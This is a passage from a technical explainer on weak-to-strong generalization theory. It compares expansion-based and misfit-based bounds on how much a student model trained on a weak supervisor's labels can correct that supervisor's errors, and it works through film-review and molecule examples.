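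With sentence embeddings, the student on balance corrected more than half of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews. On positive reviews, its average gain of two points was smaller than the variation between training runs, and in the worst of five runs it was less accurate than the rule. This difference is expected under the theory, since the researchers estimated c to be 0.85 for negative reviews and only 0.50 for positive ones.

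A richer hypothesis class can weaken the theorem's bound by making the supervisor easier to copy, which lowers c, but it can also tighten the bound by lowering the disagreement term. Lang and colleagues cite empirical work in which the better choice of class varied by problem.

The proposition and the experiment together raise a difficulty for weak-to-strong training of large language models, because a network of GPT-4's size can very probably represent the labelling of a GPT-2-level supervisor. If the hypothesis class is everything the network can represent, the premise fails and the theorem does not apply to the OpenAI experiment. The theorem can still apply to the smaller class of classifiers that a particular training procedure produces. Lang and colleagues used this narrower class when they estimated c, but nobody has a good description of it for a large network before training.

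### Inputs that the supervisor leaves unlabelled

The embedding student was right on most of the unlabelled reviews, although it saw none of them in training. Lang and colleagues call this coverage expansion and prove a separate theorem for it, with two expansion premises:

- The unlabelled inputs on which a classifier is consistent but *wrong* have enough *correctly* labelled neighbours.
- The unlabelled inputs on which a classifier is consistent and *right* have enough *wrongly* labelled neighbours.

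"Enough" again means more than c times the set's share, for every classifier in the hypothesis class and every such set larger than q. The student must also fit the labels fairly well, with disagreement plus the inconsistent share below c(1 − q − α). Then

error on unlabelled inputs ≤ max{q, (disagreement − cα)/(c(1 − 2α))} + [1 + α/(1 − 2α)] × inconsistent share.

Disagreement is still a share of the labelled inputs, but the inconsistent share now refers to the unlabelled ones.

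Correctly labelled neighbours help to bound e, the student's error on the unlabelled inputs. If a consistent student misclassifies an unlabelled review, it also misclassifies that review's labelled paraphrases, and these mistakes count as disagreement where the paraphrases' labels are right. A student whose predictions rarely differ from the labels has therefore made few such mistakes. For a fully consistent student, this argument alone gives e ≤ disagreement/(c(1 − α)), which is 0.139 with the same numbers as before (α = 0.10, c = 0.8, disagreement 0.10).

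The premise about wrongly labelled neighbours seems perverse at first, but it tightens the bound considerably. Suppose "a dull waste of two hours" is unlabelled and its paraphrase "an incredible waste of two hours" has the pseudolabel "positive". A consistent student that classifies the first text correctly has to reject the label of the second. Being right on unlabelled inputs thus uses up some of the disagreement, and less is left over for mistakes. Adding the two kinds of disagreement gives

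disagreement ≥ c(1 − α)e + cα(1 − e),

and solving for e gives the bound in the theorem. In the example it is (0.10 − 0.08)/(0.8 × 0.8) = 0.031, less than a quarter of the earlier figure, provided that q is no higher than that.

The formula does not include coverage, the share of inputs that the supervisor labels. Coverage has an indirect effect through c, because an unlabelled input has more potential labelled neighbours when the supervisor labels more of the data. But the supervisor may also be less accurate on the additional inputs, which raises α. In practice, Lang and colleagues report no consistent relation between coverage and the student's performance.

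Blum and Mitchell's co-training setting is a special case. In it, the supervisor uses only the links to a web page, the student uses only the page's text, and the links and text are independent within each class. If pages with identical text count as neighbours, the student is automatically consistent, and c = 1 and q = 0. Both the sharper correction bound and the bound for unlabelled inputs then become (disagreement − α)/(1 − 2α), so a student whose disagreement with the supervisor equals the supervisor's error rate α makes no mistakes.

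### Consistency on average

In both theorems so far, a review is inconsistent if even one paraphrase changes the student's answer. Lang and colleagues also prove both theorems for a student that gives most inputs the same label as *most* of their neighbours.

Let γ be the probability that the student gives different labels to a random input and a random neighbour of it. For a tolerance η, the student is η-consistent at an input if it gives a different label to at most a fraction η of that input's neighbours. By Markov's inequality, the student is not η-consistent on at most a fraction γ/η of inputs. The theorems then hold with γ/η as the inconsistent fraction if the data satisfy a stronger condition called robust expansion.

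The stronger condition is necessary because a few rare paraphrases can give a set a large neighbourhood. Nearly all paraphrases of a group of reviews might fall among a few texts, while a handful of rare ones reach many others. Ordinary expansion counts every text reached. But an η-consistent student may change its answer on exactly those rare paraphrases, and then they don't help correct any labels.

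Robust expansion excludes this case by weighting the connections. Lang and colleagues link every pair of neighbours in a graph and weight each link by the product of the two inputs' probabilities. Links that carry up to a fraction η of the total weight attached to a set may then be deleted. No matter which links are deleted, the set's remaining neighbours must still make up more than c times the set's share. With η = 0 this is ordinary expansion.

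The definition limits the available tolerance. Suppose one in ten neighbours of each correctly labelled review has a wrong pseudolabel, and these connections are spread evenly over all the wrongly labelled reviews in the class. With η = 0.10, the opponent can delete every connection to a wrong label, and c drops to zero. With η = 0.02, it can delete a fifth of them, which leaves c at about 0.8. If the student changes its answer on one random neighbour in a thousand (γ = 0.001), the inconsistent share is then at most 0.05. This adds 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125 to the simple bound of 0.08. The total is 0.0925, which is still just under α.

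So the average-case theorem, unlike the worst-case version, can still apply when every review has a paraphrase that changes the student's answer. But in this example it requires a student whose answers very rarely change under paraphrasing. At γ = 0.002, the simple bound would be 0.105, which would no longer guarantee an improvement.

### Comparison with the self-training bound

The two correction theorems use expansion in opposite directions. Wei and colleagues require the mistakes that the student has kept to have many correctly labelled neighbours, while Lang and colleagues require the inputs that the student gets right to have many wrongly labelled neighbours.

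To compare them, Lang and colleagues restated a more general form of the earlier result in their own terms. The kept mistakes must now expand by a factor c greater than α/(1 − α), with an exemption for sets that make up no more than a share q of the wrongly labelled inputs. A fully consistent student then satisfies

student error ≤ disagreement − α + 2qα,

which is the same as K ≥ (1 − q)α. The student corrects everything except an exempt remainder. With α = 0.10, disagreement of 0.10 and q = 0.2, the bound is 0.04, lower than both 0.08 and 0.044. Where its premises hold, then, the older approach can give the stronger guarantee.

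The restated theorem's premises hold less often. On the positive film reviews, the measured expansion in this direction was below the threshold, so the theorem did not apply. The newer theorem needs only c > 0, though a small c guarantees few corrections. The restated theorem also applies only to students that fit the pseudolabels closely. In the co-training case with q = 0, disagreement must be at most α, the lowest value any student can reach there. A finite training set cannot ensure that a student reaches it. The newer theorem covers any disagreement up to 1 − α in that case.

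The newer bound also gives inconsistency less weight when α is below one third, since the restated bound multiplies the inconsistent share by 2. The self-training objective contains c, so a developer must know the amount of expansion before training. In the newer theorem, c appears only in the bound, and the student can be any member of its class. The target function need not belong to that class, so the theorem does not assume realizability.

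But the newer theorem leaves more unknown until after training. Wei and colleagues use only α, c and μ to predict the error of a student that minimises their objective. Lang and colleagues also need to know the student's disagreement and inconsistency, and their theorem doesn't guarantee that training will keep these low.

### Later work

Lang and colleagues suggest a general approach but do not propose a specific training method. The approach is to find a combination of neighbourhoods and student class that expands, then train the student to fit the pseudolabels while keeping its predictions as consistent as possible between neighbours. They leave reward modelling, where the OpenAI students recovered the least of the performance gap, as an open problem.

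*DC-W2S* (2026) applies related ideas to a task of that kind. It trains process reward models, which score the individual steps of a chain of reasoning, on weak labels for biology problems. The method selects which labelled steps to train on and encourages similar scores for steps with similar meaning. A theorem in the paper bounds how well a student with such smooth scores generalizes to new data when an opponent can replace a step with one of its neighbours. This type of bound controls the gap between training and test performance. Showing that the weak labels' mistakes get corrected requires a separate argument about the labels.

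Other proofs derive correction from how the student learns, without using neighbourhoods. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) specifies exactly how the data are generated and proves that weak-to-strong generalization can result from the features a student learns in training. Such a proof can explain why training produces a good student, which the expansion theorems assume, but it applies only to data of the specified form. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a paper on choosing weak supervisors by what their students inherit, cites further proofs for networks with random features. It also cites a proof by Mulgund and Pabbaraju that relates the student's gain to its misfit, the loss that remains on the supervisor's labels after training.

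## Misfit: the gain measured by what the student does not fit

In May 2024, the same month in which the expansion bounds for weak supervisors appeared, Charikar and colleagues published a theorem that uses neither neighbourhoods nor consistency. It applies when the labels are numbers, such as a film's star rating, and training minimises squared loss. The supervisor's error is then the mean squared difference between the pseudolabels and the true labels. The student's error is the same average for the student's outputs. The misfit is the mean squared difference between the trained student's outputs and the pseudolabels. Under three premises,

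student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit.

The student's gain is therefore at least as large as its misfit.

### The premises

In the theorem, the student is a pretrained network whose internal representation of the input stays fixed, while training adjusts a small final layer called the head. The student's class consists of every function that some head can compute from the representation. The theorem has these premises:

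- The class is convex: if it contains two functions, it also contains every weighted average of them. Linear heads meet this condition, because averaging the weights of two linear heads averages their outputs.
- Training finds the exact minimiser, the member of the class with the lowest misfit over the whole distribution of inputs, not just over a training sample.
- The target is realizable, so the class contains it.

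The supervisor can be any function at all, and its errors can be as systematic as those of the film-review rule.

### Why the gain is at least the misfit

In the proof, functions are points in a space, and the squared distance between two functions is their mean squared difference. Let *s* be the supervisor, *f* the trained student and *g* the target, and write E for an average over inputs. Then *f* is the projection of *s* onto the student's class, meaning the function in that class closest to *s*.

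1. Write *s* − *g* as (*s* − *f*) + (*f* − *g*) and expand the square. This gives supervisor error = misfit + student error − 2E[(*s* − *f*)(*g* − *f*)].
2. Move the student a small fraction *t* of the way towards the target. By realizability the target is in the class, and by convexity the new point is too.
3. The misfit of the new point is misfit − 2*t*E[(*s* − *f*)(*g* − *f*)] + *t*² × student error. This cannot be lower than the original misfit, since the student was already the closest point. So 2E[(*s* − *f*)(*g* − *f*)] is at most *t* × student error.
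4. That holds however small *t* is, so the average E[(*s* − *f*)(*g* − *f*)] cannot be positive. By step 1, the supervisor's error is at least the misfit plus the student's error.

The triangle with corners *s*, *f* and *g* has an angle of at least 90 degrees at the student. If the angle is exactly 90 degrees, Pythagoras' theorem gives equality.

### An error the student copies and an error it drops

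Suppose three features describe a film review. The feature *u* is +1 if the review is favourable and −1 if it is hostile, *z* is +1 for long reviews and −1 for short ones, and *v* is +1 if the word "incredible" occurs and −1 otherwise. If each feature takes its two values equally often and the features are uncorrelated, they are orthonormal, meaning that each has a mean square of 1 and the product of any two averages zero.

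The target is *u*. The supervisor computes *u* + 0.6*z* + 0.8*v*, so it overrates long reviews and reviews that contain "incredible". Its error is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.00. The student can compute any weighted sum of *u* and *z*, but it has no access to *v*.

The closest the student can get to the supervisor is *u* + 0.6*z*. Its misfit is 0.64 and its error is 0.36, exactly the supervisor's error minus the misfit. The student copies the whole error about length, called the inherited error, because copying it improves the fit. It does not copy the error about "incredible" because it cannot represent that error.

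*Accuracy Is Not Value* derives the same split for any student that projects onto a linear class. When the target is realizable, the gain is the part of the supervisor's error that lies outside the class, so two supervisors with the same total error can produce students with different errors. A supervisor that computes *u* + 0.8*z* + 0.6*v* also has an error of 1.00, but its student has an error of 0.64 instead of 0.36.

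Changing the student in the example shows what the premises contribute. The supervisor is *u* + 0.6*z* + 0.8*v* in every row:

| Student | Trained student | Misfit | 1.00 − misfit | Student error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any weights on *u* and *z* | *u* + 0.6*z* | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Weight on *z* limited to ±0.3 | *u* + 0.3*z* | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Only *u* or *u* + 1.1*z* available | *u* + 1.1*z* | 0.89 | 0.11 | 1.21 |
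| Any weights, training stopped a quarter of the way from zero | 0.25*u* + 0.15*z* | 1.41 | −0.41 | 0.59 |

The limit on *z* leaves the class convex, and the student does better than the bound. In the third row, the class has only two members and is not convex. The wrong member is closer to the supervisor, so the student becomes less accurate than its supervisor. In the last row, training stops before it reaches the minimiser. Much of the misfit then comes from unfinished training, and the supposed upper bound on an average of squares is negative, which is impossible. If the third premise fails and the target lies outside the class, the student can lose accuracy even when the misfit is large.

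### Finite samples and targets the student can only approximate

No real student meets the premises exactly, so Charikar and colleagues proved a second version. Let ε be the error of the best function in the student's class, *n* the number of pseudolabelled examples, and *C* a constant that measures the complexity of the class. If all outputs are bounded, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit + O(√ε) + O((*C*/*n*)^¼) + O((log(1/δ)/*n*)^¼).

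The O-notation omits constant factors. The class must still be convex, and the student must still minimise the misfit exactly, but now only on the *n* examples.

The square root of ε appears because the triangle inequality holds for distances but not for their squares. Even a small ε therefore weakens the bound a lot. Suppose the target in the example is instead *u* + 0.1*w*, where *w* is another uncorrelated feature that neither model uses. Then ε is only 0.01, the supervisor's error is 1.01, the misfit is still 0.64, and the student's error is 0.37. With the constants from the proof, the terms in ε add 0.34, so the theorem guarantees only that the student's error is at most 0.71. That is still an improvement on the supervisor, but a much smaller one than the student achieves.

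The fourth roots arise in a similar way. Sampling changes the measured misfit by an amount of order 1/√*n*, and another use of the triangle inequality takes the square root of that. At *n* = 10,000, the fourth root of 1/*n* is 0.1, before any constants. Reducing it to 0.01 takes 100 million examples. If the complexity constant *C* were 768, the number of inputs to a linear head on a standard-size BERT language model, the term would increase to 0.53 at *n* = 10,000. At any ordinary sample size, this formula could not give a useful guarantee for a supervisor whose squared error is 0.10. However, the rate is a worst case, and real students may come much closer to the exact theorem.

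### Experiments with artificial tasks and molecules

Charikar and colleagues first compared gain and misfit on artificial data. A randomly initialised five-layer network served as the true representation, and each task applied a random linear head to it. They pretrained a two-layer supervisor and an eight-layer student on 10 tasks with 2,000 examples each, then froze both representations. For each of 100 new tasks, they fitted the supervisor's head to 2,000 true labels and the student's head to the supervisor's labels on 2,000 fresh inputs.

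The gain was almost exactly equal to the misfit, as the theory predicts for linear heads. The result was the same when the researchers gave the student the true representation, which makes the target realizable. It also held approximately when they made the class non-convex by adding a nonlinear function after the linear head. The theorem assumes convexity, but this result suggests that convexity may not be necessary. When the researchers swapped the two models, so that the student had the worse representation, the misfit instead measured the student's loss of accuracy.

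The real data were three collections of molecules with measured physical properties such as solubility. The student was MolBERT, a 12-layer network pretrained on molecules for 100 passes through the data. The supervisors were two-layer networks of eight different widths, pretrained for only two passes. The researchers again trained linear heads and averaged the results over three ways of splitting the data. These are some of their figures:

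| Dataset | Supervisor width | Supervisor error − misfit | Student's true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipop | 96 | 0.90 | 1.07 |
| Lipop | 8 | 1.20 | 1.24 |
| ESOL | 96 | −0.89 | 1.39 |
| ESOL | 24 | 0.49 | 1.63 |
| FreeSolv | 32 | −0.16 | 5.00 |
| FreeSolv | 64 | 2.91 | 3.84 |

The last column exceeds the one before it in all 24 combinations of dataset and supervisor, including the 18 not shown here, which could not happen if the exact theorem applied. On Lipop the misfit overstated the gain by 0.04 to 0.17, which is small next to errors of about 1.1. On ESOL the overstatement was 1.1 to 3.4, and on FreeSolv it was as much as 6.5. Because five of the supposed upper bounds are negative, Charikar and colleagues conclude that the error terms in their second theorem are not negligible.

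The misfit was more useful for ranking students than for predicting their errors. The researchers suggest training one student per supervisor and choosing the student for which the supervisor's error minus the misfit is smallest. This rule picked the most accurate student on Lipop and ESOL. On FreeSolv, it picked a student with an error of 5.00, while the best student had an error of 3.84. To apply the rule, a developer needs true labels to measure the supervisor's error.

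### Cross-entropy needs the reverse order

Classifiers usually output probabilities and train on cross-entropy instead of squared loss. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, showed that the projection argument works for a large family of losses called Bregman divergences. Each of them comes from a strictly convex function φ:

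D(*x*, *y*) = φ(*x*) − φ(*y*) − φ′(*y*)(*x* − *y*).

This is the height of φ at *x* above the tangent line drawn at *y*. When φ(*x*) = *x*², it is the squared difference. When φ is negative entropy, it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(*p*‖*q*), which measures how badly the probabilities *q* describe outcomes that follow *p*. Cross-entropy with true probabilities *p* differs from KL(*p*‖*q*) by an amount that does not depend on *q*, so the gain is the same under both.

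For a convex class and a realizable target, the inequality becomes

average D(target, student) ≤ average D(target, supervisor) − average D(student, supervisor).

The bound still holds if the student only comes close to the minimum misfit, but with a small extra term. It also assumes sequential consistency, a technical condition that two outputs converge if the divergence between them goes to zero. KL divergence satisfies this condition.

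The order of the arguments matters because most Bregman divergences are not symmetric. The misfit puts the student first, so training has to minimise KL(student‖supervisor), whereas ordinary training on pseudolabels minimises KL(supervisor‖student).

Suppose the student cannot tell apart two equally common kinds of film review, so it has to give both the same probability of being positive. The true probability is 0.9 for both, but the supervisor gives 0.9 to one kind and 0.5 to the other. The supervisor's loss, measured by KL divergence from the true probabilities, is 0.184.

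| Training minimises | Student's probability | Student's loss | Gain | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(student‖supervisor) | 0.75 | 0.072 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| KL(supervisor‖student) | 0.70 | 0.116 | 0.068 | 0.102 |

The gain equals the misfit when the order is reversed. With the ordinary order, the student still improves on its supervisor, but by less than its misfit, so a developer who treated the misfit as a guaranteed gain would overestimate the improvement. The reversed order does not always produce the better student. For example, the ordinary student would be exactly right if the true probability were 0.7.

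### Mixing several heads when the class is not convex

Standard classifiers violate the convexity premise. A logistic head computes a linear score and passes it through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. Averaging the probabilities from two heads generally gives a function that no single head can produce, so Mulgund and Pabbaraju let the student average the probabilities from *k* logistic heads. Training chooses both the heads and their weights.

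Averages of any number of heads form a convex class, and a random sample of *k* heads approximates such an average. Using only *k* heads adds a term of order 1/√*k* to the bound for two labels, or √(*c*/*k*) for *c* labels. With 100 heads, this term is about 0.1 for two labels and 3.2 for 1,000 labels, before constants. The heads must also keep their probabilities away from zero, which regularization can enforce. The theorem assumes that training gets close to the minimum, which is harder with the reversed loss because that loss is not convex in the heads' weights.

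In the experiments, the smallest GPT-2 model labelled four text datasets for three larger GPT-2 models, each with 100 heads. Every student had a lower test loss than its supervisor, and larger students had both a larger misfit and a lower loss. But the misfit was consistently larger than the gain. One reason was that the target was not realizable, since even students trained on true labels had a considerable loss. When the researchers instead measured all losses against the predictions of the best such student, which made the target realizable by construction, gain and misfit matched much more closely. Similar experiments with images showed the same pattern. Increasing the number of heads, *k*, from 1 to 100 brought misfit and gain closer together on every dataset except ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels.

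Two things limit how far these results apply to value labels. First, the theorem is about loss, not accuracy, and a student can lower its loss by becoming less confident in wrong answers without changing any of them. Second, OpenAI's published code includes one dataset of preferences between assistant responses, but the researchers left it out because earlier results on it were so noisy that no model seemed to do better than guessing.

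### A bound without convexity or realizability

The newest misfit bound drops several premises at once. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, require neither convexity nor realizability nor sequential consistency, and they do not assume that the student minimises the misfit. Instead they average over training runs as well as inputs, and they add an explicit remainder. For squared loss the bound is

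student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit + 2√(student error) × √(squared distance from the student to its average supervisor).

A student's average supervisor is the average of the supervisors from all runs that end with that same student, if the whole procedure is repeated many times with fresh data and new random starting weights. Xu and colleagues call this the posterior mean teacher. If the student equals it, the remainder is zero and the gain is exactly the misfit.

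In the earlier example, suppose the supervisor's weight on "incredible" varies between training runs and is +0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability. The student is *u* + 0.6*z* in either case. The two signs cancel, so the average supervisor is also *u* + 0.6*z*, the remainder is zero, and the gain is 0.64. If the weight is instead +0.8 in every run, the average supervisor is the supervisor itself, and the remainder is 2 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. The bound rises to 1.32, which is higher than the supervisor's error, even though the student is the same.

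The new bound therefore doesn't need the geometric premises, but the errors that the student drops must vary from one training run to the next. For a supervisor with a stable bias, the original theorem can guarantee much more. Xu and colleagues do recover that theorem from an earlier step of their proof, because under the theorem's premises the quantity that the remainder bounds is never positive.

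They also prove that the remainder vanishes when the supervisor is linear, with weights that vary randomly with variance *B*, and the student is a much larger model trained on fewer examples than the input has dimensions. The student is trained by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights). If γ is the ratio of examples to dimensions, the misfit approaches *B*(1 − γ). With half as many examples as dimensions, the gain approaches half of *B*. This explains why a large student can help, which the earlier theorems do not. But the misfit falls towards this limit as the student grows, so the largest student does not necessarily have the largest gain.

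Averaging the predictions of several real supervisors approximates the average supervisor. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the same small model on separate portions of the data and combined the predictions. Students trained on these combined labels had lower test loss than students trained on a single supervisor's labels.

They also compared ordinary cross-entropy with a reversed version on preference data, using six pairs of supervisor and student. On harmlessness comparisons from Anthropic's constitutional training, the ordinary loss gave the more accurate student in five of the six pairs. On an Anthropic dataset of human preferences, the reversed loss was better in all six, by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points. The reversed loss works better when the supervisor's confidence is low. A combined loss that used it only for the supervisor's least confident labels beat both for all six pairs on the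 harmlessness data but only three on the human preferences.

### Why more disagreement helps one bound and hurts the other

A larger misfit lowers the misfit bound, while more disagreement raises the expansion bound. The counts of corrected errors K and new errors N explain the difference. With two labels, the student's error equals α − disagreement + 2N. Step 1 of the projection proof, rearranged, has the same structure:

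student error = supervisor error − misfit + 2E[(*s* − *f*)(*g* − *f*)].

If all three functions output only 0 or 1, the resemblance is exact. The product (*s* − *f*)(*g* − *f*) is then 1 where the pseudolabel is right and the student is wrong, and 0 everywhere else, so its average is N. For squared loss, the premises of the misfit theorem ensure that this average is not positive, which corresponds to having no new errors, so any additional misfit must be improvement.

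For classifiers that output only 0 or 1, this is only an analogy. Averaging two different classifiers gives ½ wherever they disagree, so a class with more than one such classifier is not convex and the theorem does not apply. With hard labels, a developer would have to assume that N is zero.

Expansion theorems bound K from below and use the equivalent formula α + disagreement − 2K, so disagreement beyond the guaranteed corrections counts as new error. For α = 0.10 and an expansion factor of 0.8, the two ways of counting give:

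| Disagreement | Student error if N = 0 | Sharper expansion bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.044 |
| 0.12 | −0.02 | 0.068 |

They agree at 0.08, the least disagreement a fully consistent student can have. At 0.12, N cannot be zero, because the student disagrees with the supervisor more often than the supervisor is wrong.

A developer also cannot improve a student simply by making it fit the supervisor less closely. The exact misfit theorem assumes that training finds the student in the class closest to the supervisor, so the misfit is the distance from the supervisor to that class. A student with a larger misfit would violate this assumption. Comparing misfits is therefore informative only across supervisors or classes, with each student fully trained. The expansion theorem of Lang and colleagues covers students that fit less well, so it has to allow for disagreement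 caused by poor training.

The two approaches can be combined. In the example with *u*, *z* and *v*, the student inherits the supervisor's error about length. Suppose that every long review has a short paraphrase, and training requires the student to give both the same rating. The student can no longer use *z*, so its class shrinks to multiples of *u*. This class is still convex and contains the target. The misfit rises from 0.64 to 1.00, and the student's error falls from 0.36 to zero.

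## Whether correction can be detected without true labels

A developer without true labels can still measure disagreement, misfit and, by paraphrasing inputs, the student's consistency. But the expansion bound also depends on the factor c, and the misfit bound assumes that the student's class contains the target. To find out whether training corrected any errors, the developer would have to check these premises without knowing the right answers.

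### Estimating expansion from a sample

Lang and colleagues proved that a finite sample can, in principle, show whether data expand, which earlier papers on expansion had not done. In their correction bound, c is the smallest value of the ratio

share of the wrongly labelled inputs that have a neighbour in the set ÷ share of the correctly labelled inputs that lie in the set

over all reliable sets larger than the exempt size q. (A classifier's reliable set contains the correctly labelled inputs on which it is right and consistent.) The second share is a simple count. The first is harder to measure, because a sample hardly ever contains two reviews that paraphrase each other. The researchers therefore generated the neighbours:

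1. Take a negative review that the rule mislabels, such as one that calls watching the film "an incredible burden". A paraphrase model rewrites it without using "incredible" or "horrible", so the rule gives the new text no label.
2. GPT-4 paraphrases a sentence of the new text so that it includes "horrible". The rule labels this version correctly.
3. If the final version lies in a classifier's reliable set, the original review has a neighbour in that set.

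This count can only underestimate the first share, since a review may have other neighbours in the set that the models did not generate.

The sampling guarantee limits how far the measured ratio can exceed the true one for any set in the family. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of wrongly labelled examples and grows with the complexity of the family, but the constants in its formula are very large. If the reliable sets are as complex as a linear classifier on embeddings of 768 numbers, and each holds at least half of the correctly labelled reviews, the formula requires over a billion wrongly labelled reviews to reduce the margin to 0.1. The experiment's 25,000 training reviews include roughly 100 wrongly labelled negative ones. The formula covers the worst case, so the actual sampling error may be much smaller, but the theorem does not guarantee that the measured values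 are close to the true ones.

The smallest ratio is also hard to compute. One set with too few neighbours is enough to disprove expansion, but proving that no such set exists is coNP-complete if every subset counts, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. It is an open question whether the smaller family of reliable sets can be checked faster. Lang and colleagues estimated the smallest ratio by training the student five times, each time on a random 80% of the labelled reviews, computing the ratio for each trained student and keeping the smallest. A sixth student might have had a smaller ratio, so this method can overestimate c. The generated neighbours can make the estimate too low, and nobody knows which error is larger.

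The procedure relies on true labels throughout. It uses them to determine which pseudolabels are wrong and where a classifier is right. Each paraphrase must also keep the true label of the original, and the researchers checked this with a classifier trained on true labels, which itself makes some mistakes. They offer the measurements as evidence that their assumptions can hold, and do not propose them as a training tool. If a developer used the student's answers in place of the true labels, every disagreement with the pseudolabels would count as a correction by definition.

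### The film-review measurements

Lang and colleagues trained the students without true labels. They used accuracy on held-out pseudolabels to decide when to stop training, and they did not tune any settings. They compared the bound with the student's true error on the reviews labeled by the rule. The last two rows of this table follow from their figures, using the two-label formulas K = (α + disagreement − student error)/2 and N = (disagreement + student error − α)/2.

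| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor error rate α | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Measured c | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Disagreement | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Bound on student error | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Student error | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Corrected errors K | 0.095 | 0.135 |
| New errors N | 0.025 | 0.155 |

The bound falls below α for negative reviews, where the student improved on the rule, and stays above α for positive reviews, where it did not. On negative reviews, the student corrected about 86% of the rule's mistakes and made few new ones. On positive reviews, it corrected about 41% of the mistakes but made more new errors than corrections. The theorem's lower limits on K are 0.090 and 0.123, close to the actual values for both classes.

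The disagreement and the student error are each the highest value from five training runs. The two values may come from different runs, so K and N may not describe any single student. On average over the runs, K was slightly larger than N on positive reviews too.

The result for negative reviews depends on the estimate of c, but the shortcut could have overestimated c considerably without changing the conclusion. With the same α and disagreement, the bound stays below 0.11 as long as c is above about 0.58. For positive reviews, c would have had to be about 0.56 instead of 0.50 to guarantee an improvement.

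The researchers also computed the bounds without the term for inconsistent inputs. For negative reviews, each percentage point of inconsistent inputs adds about 0.28 points to the bound, so the guarantee disappears if more than about a fifth of these reviews have a paraphrase that changes the student's answer. For positive reviews, each percentage point adds almost two points.

For the restated self-training theorem, the measured c was 0.17 for negative reviews, against a threshold of 0.12, and 0.32 for positive reviews, against a threshold of 0.49.

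On reviews that the rule leaves unlabelled, the error bounds were 0.37 for negative reviews and 0.33 for positive ones. The highest student errors were 0.16 and 0.29, respectively. Both bounds are better than guessing, but the bound for negative reviews is more than twice the actual error. Unlabelled negative reviews had many wrongly labelled neighbours (c = 0.98) but few correctly labelled ones (c = 0.16).

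### A large misfit with a negative gain

The misfit is easier to measure than expansion because it requires only the pseudolabels and the student's outputs. But inferring a gain from the misfit relies on realizability, which is an assumption about the unknown target.

In the earlier example with numerical ratings, the target was *u*, the supervisor computed *u* + 0.6*z* + 0.8*v*, and the student could use only *u* and *z*. Suppose the true rating is instead *u* + 0.9*w*, where *w* is +1 if a review praises the acting and −1 otherwise, and is uncorrelated with the other features. If the supervisor gets the *w* part right, it computes *u* + 0.6*z* + 0.8*v* + 0.9*w*, and its error is still 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.00.

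The student cannot represent *w*, so the closest it can get is still *u* + 0.6*z*. Its misfit rises from 0.64 to 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45, but its error is now 0.36 + 0.81 = 1.17, so the gain is −0.17. The student disagrees with its supervisor far more than before and is less accurate than it, because much of what the student failed to learn was correct.

If the true rating were *u* instead, the same pseudolabels and the same student would give a very different result:

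| True rating | Supervisor error | Student error | Misfit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *u* | 1.81 | 0.36 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| *u* + 0.9*w* | 1.00 | 1.17 | 1.45 | −0.17 |

*Accuracy Is Not Value* gives an exact formula for this situation. When the student is the closest member of a linear class to the supervisor, as it is here,

gain = removed error − floor.

The removed error is the part of the supervisor's error that the student cannot represent, and the floor is the error the student would have even if trained on true labels. In the first row, the floor is zero and the gain equals the misfit, as in Charikar and colleagues' theorem. In the second row, the removed error is 0.64 and the floor is 0.81.

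The formula can also be rearranged to separate what a developer can measure from what is missing. With *s* for the supervisor, *f* for the student, *g* for the target and E for an average over inputs,

gain = misfit − 2E[*g*(*s* − *f*)].

The last term measures how much of the truth lies in the part of the supervisor's output that the student did not fit, and it can't be determined from unlabelled data, however much there is. It is 2 × 0.81 = 1.62 in the second row and zero in the first.

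If the floor is known to be at most *A*, the gain must lie within 2√(*A* × misfit) of the misfit, so it is certain to be positive only if the misfit is more than 4*A*. For a misfit of 1.45, *A* must be below 0.36. When the target was *u* + 0.1*w* and the supervisor ignored *w*, the floor was 0.01 and the misfit 0.64, so the gain had to be between 0.48 and 0.80. A large misfit is therefore good evidence of correction when the student's class is known to come very close to the target. Developers would ordinarily measure how close it comes by training the same student on true labels and measuring its error.

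### Two worlds with identical unlabelled data

*Accuracy Is Not Value* shows that the missing term can't be found with more unlabelled inputs, additional supervisors or a cleverer test. It does this by describing two worlds that look exactly the same to anyone without true labels.

Let *u*, *z* and *v* be independent features that are +1 or −1 with equal probability. The student can again use *u* and *z* but not *v*. The supervisor computes 2*u* + *z* + *v*, so the student learns 2*u* + *z* and the misfit is 1. In the first world the target is ½*u* + *v*, and in the second it is −½*u* − *v*.

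| Target | Supervisor error | Student error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½*u* + *v* | 3.25 | 4.25 | −1 |
| −½*u* − *v* | 11.25 | 8.25 | 3 |

In the first world, the student drops *v*, which the supervisor has right. In the second world, the supervisor has the wrong sign on *v*, so dropping it replaces an error of 4 with an error of 1. The floor is 1 in both worlds, and the two gains are the lowest and highest possible with a misfit of 1 and a floor of 1.

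A developer has the same inputs, pseudolabels and student in both worlds, so any deterministic rule for deciding whether the student improved gives the same answer in both and is wrong in one of them. A randomized rule must be wrong at least half of the time in one of the worlds. This remains true even if the developer has unlimited unlabelled data and trains any number of students. In both worlds, a student trained on true labels would be more accurate than the supervisor, so the example is not an unusually unfavourable case.

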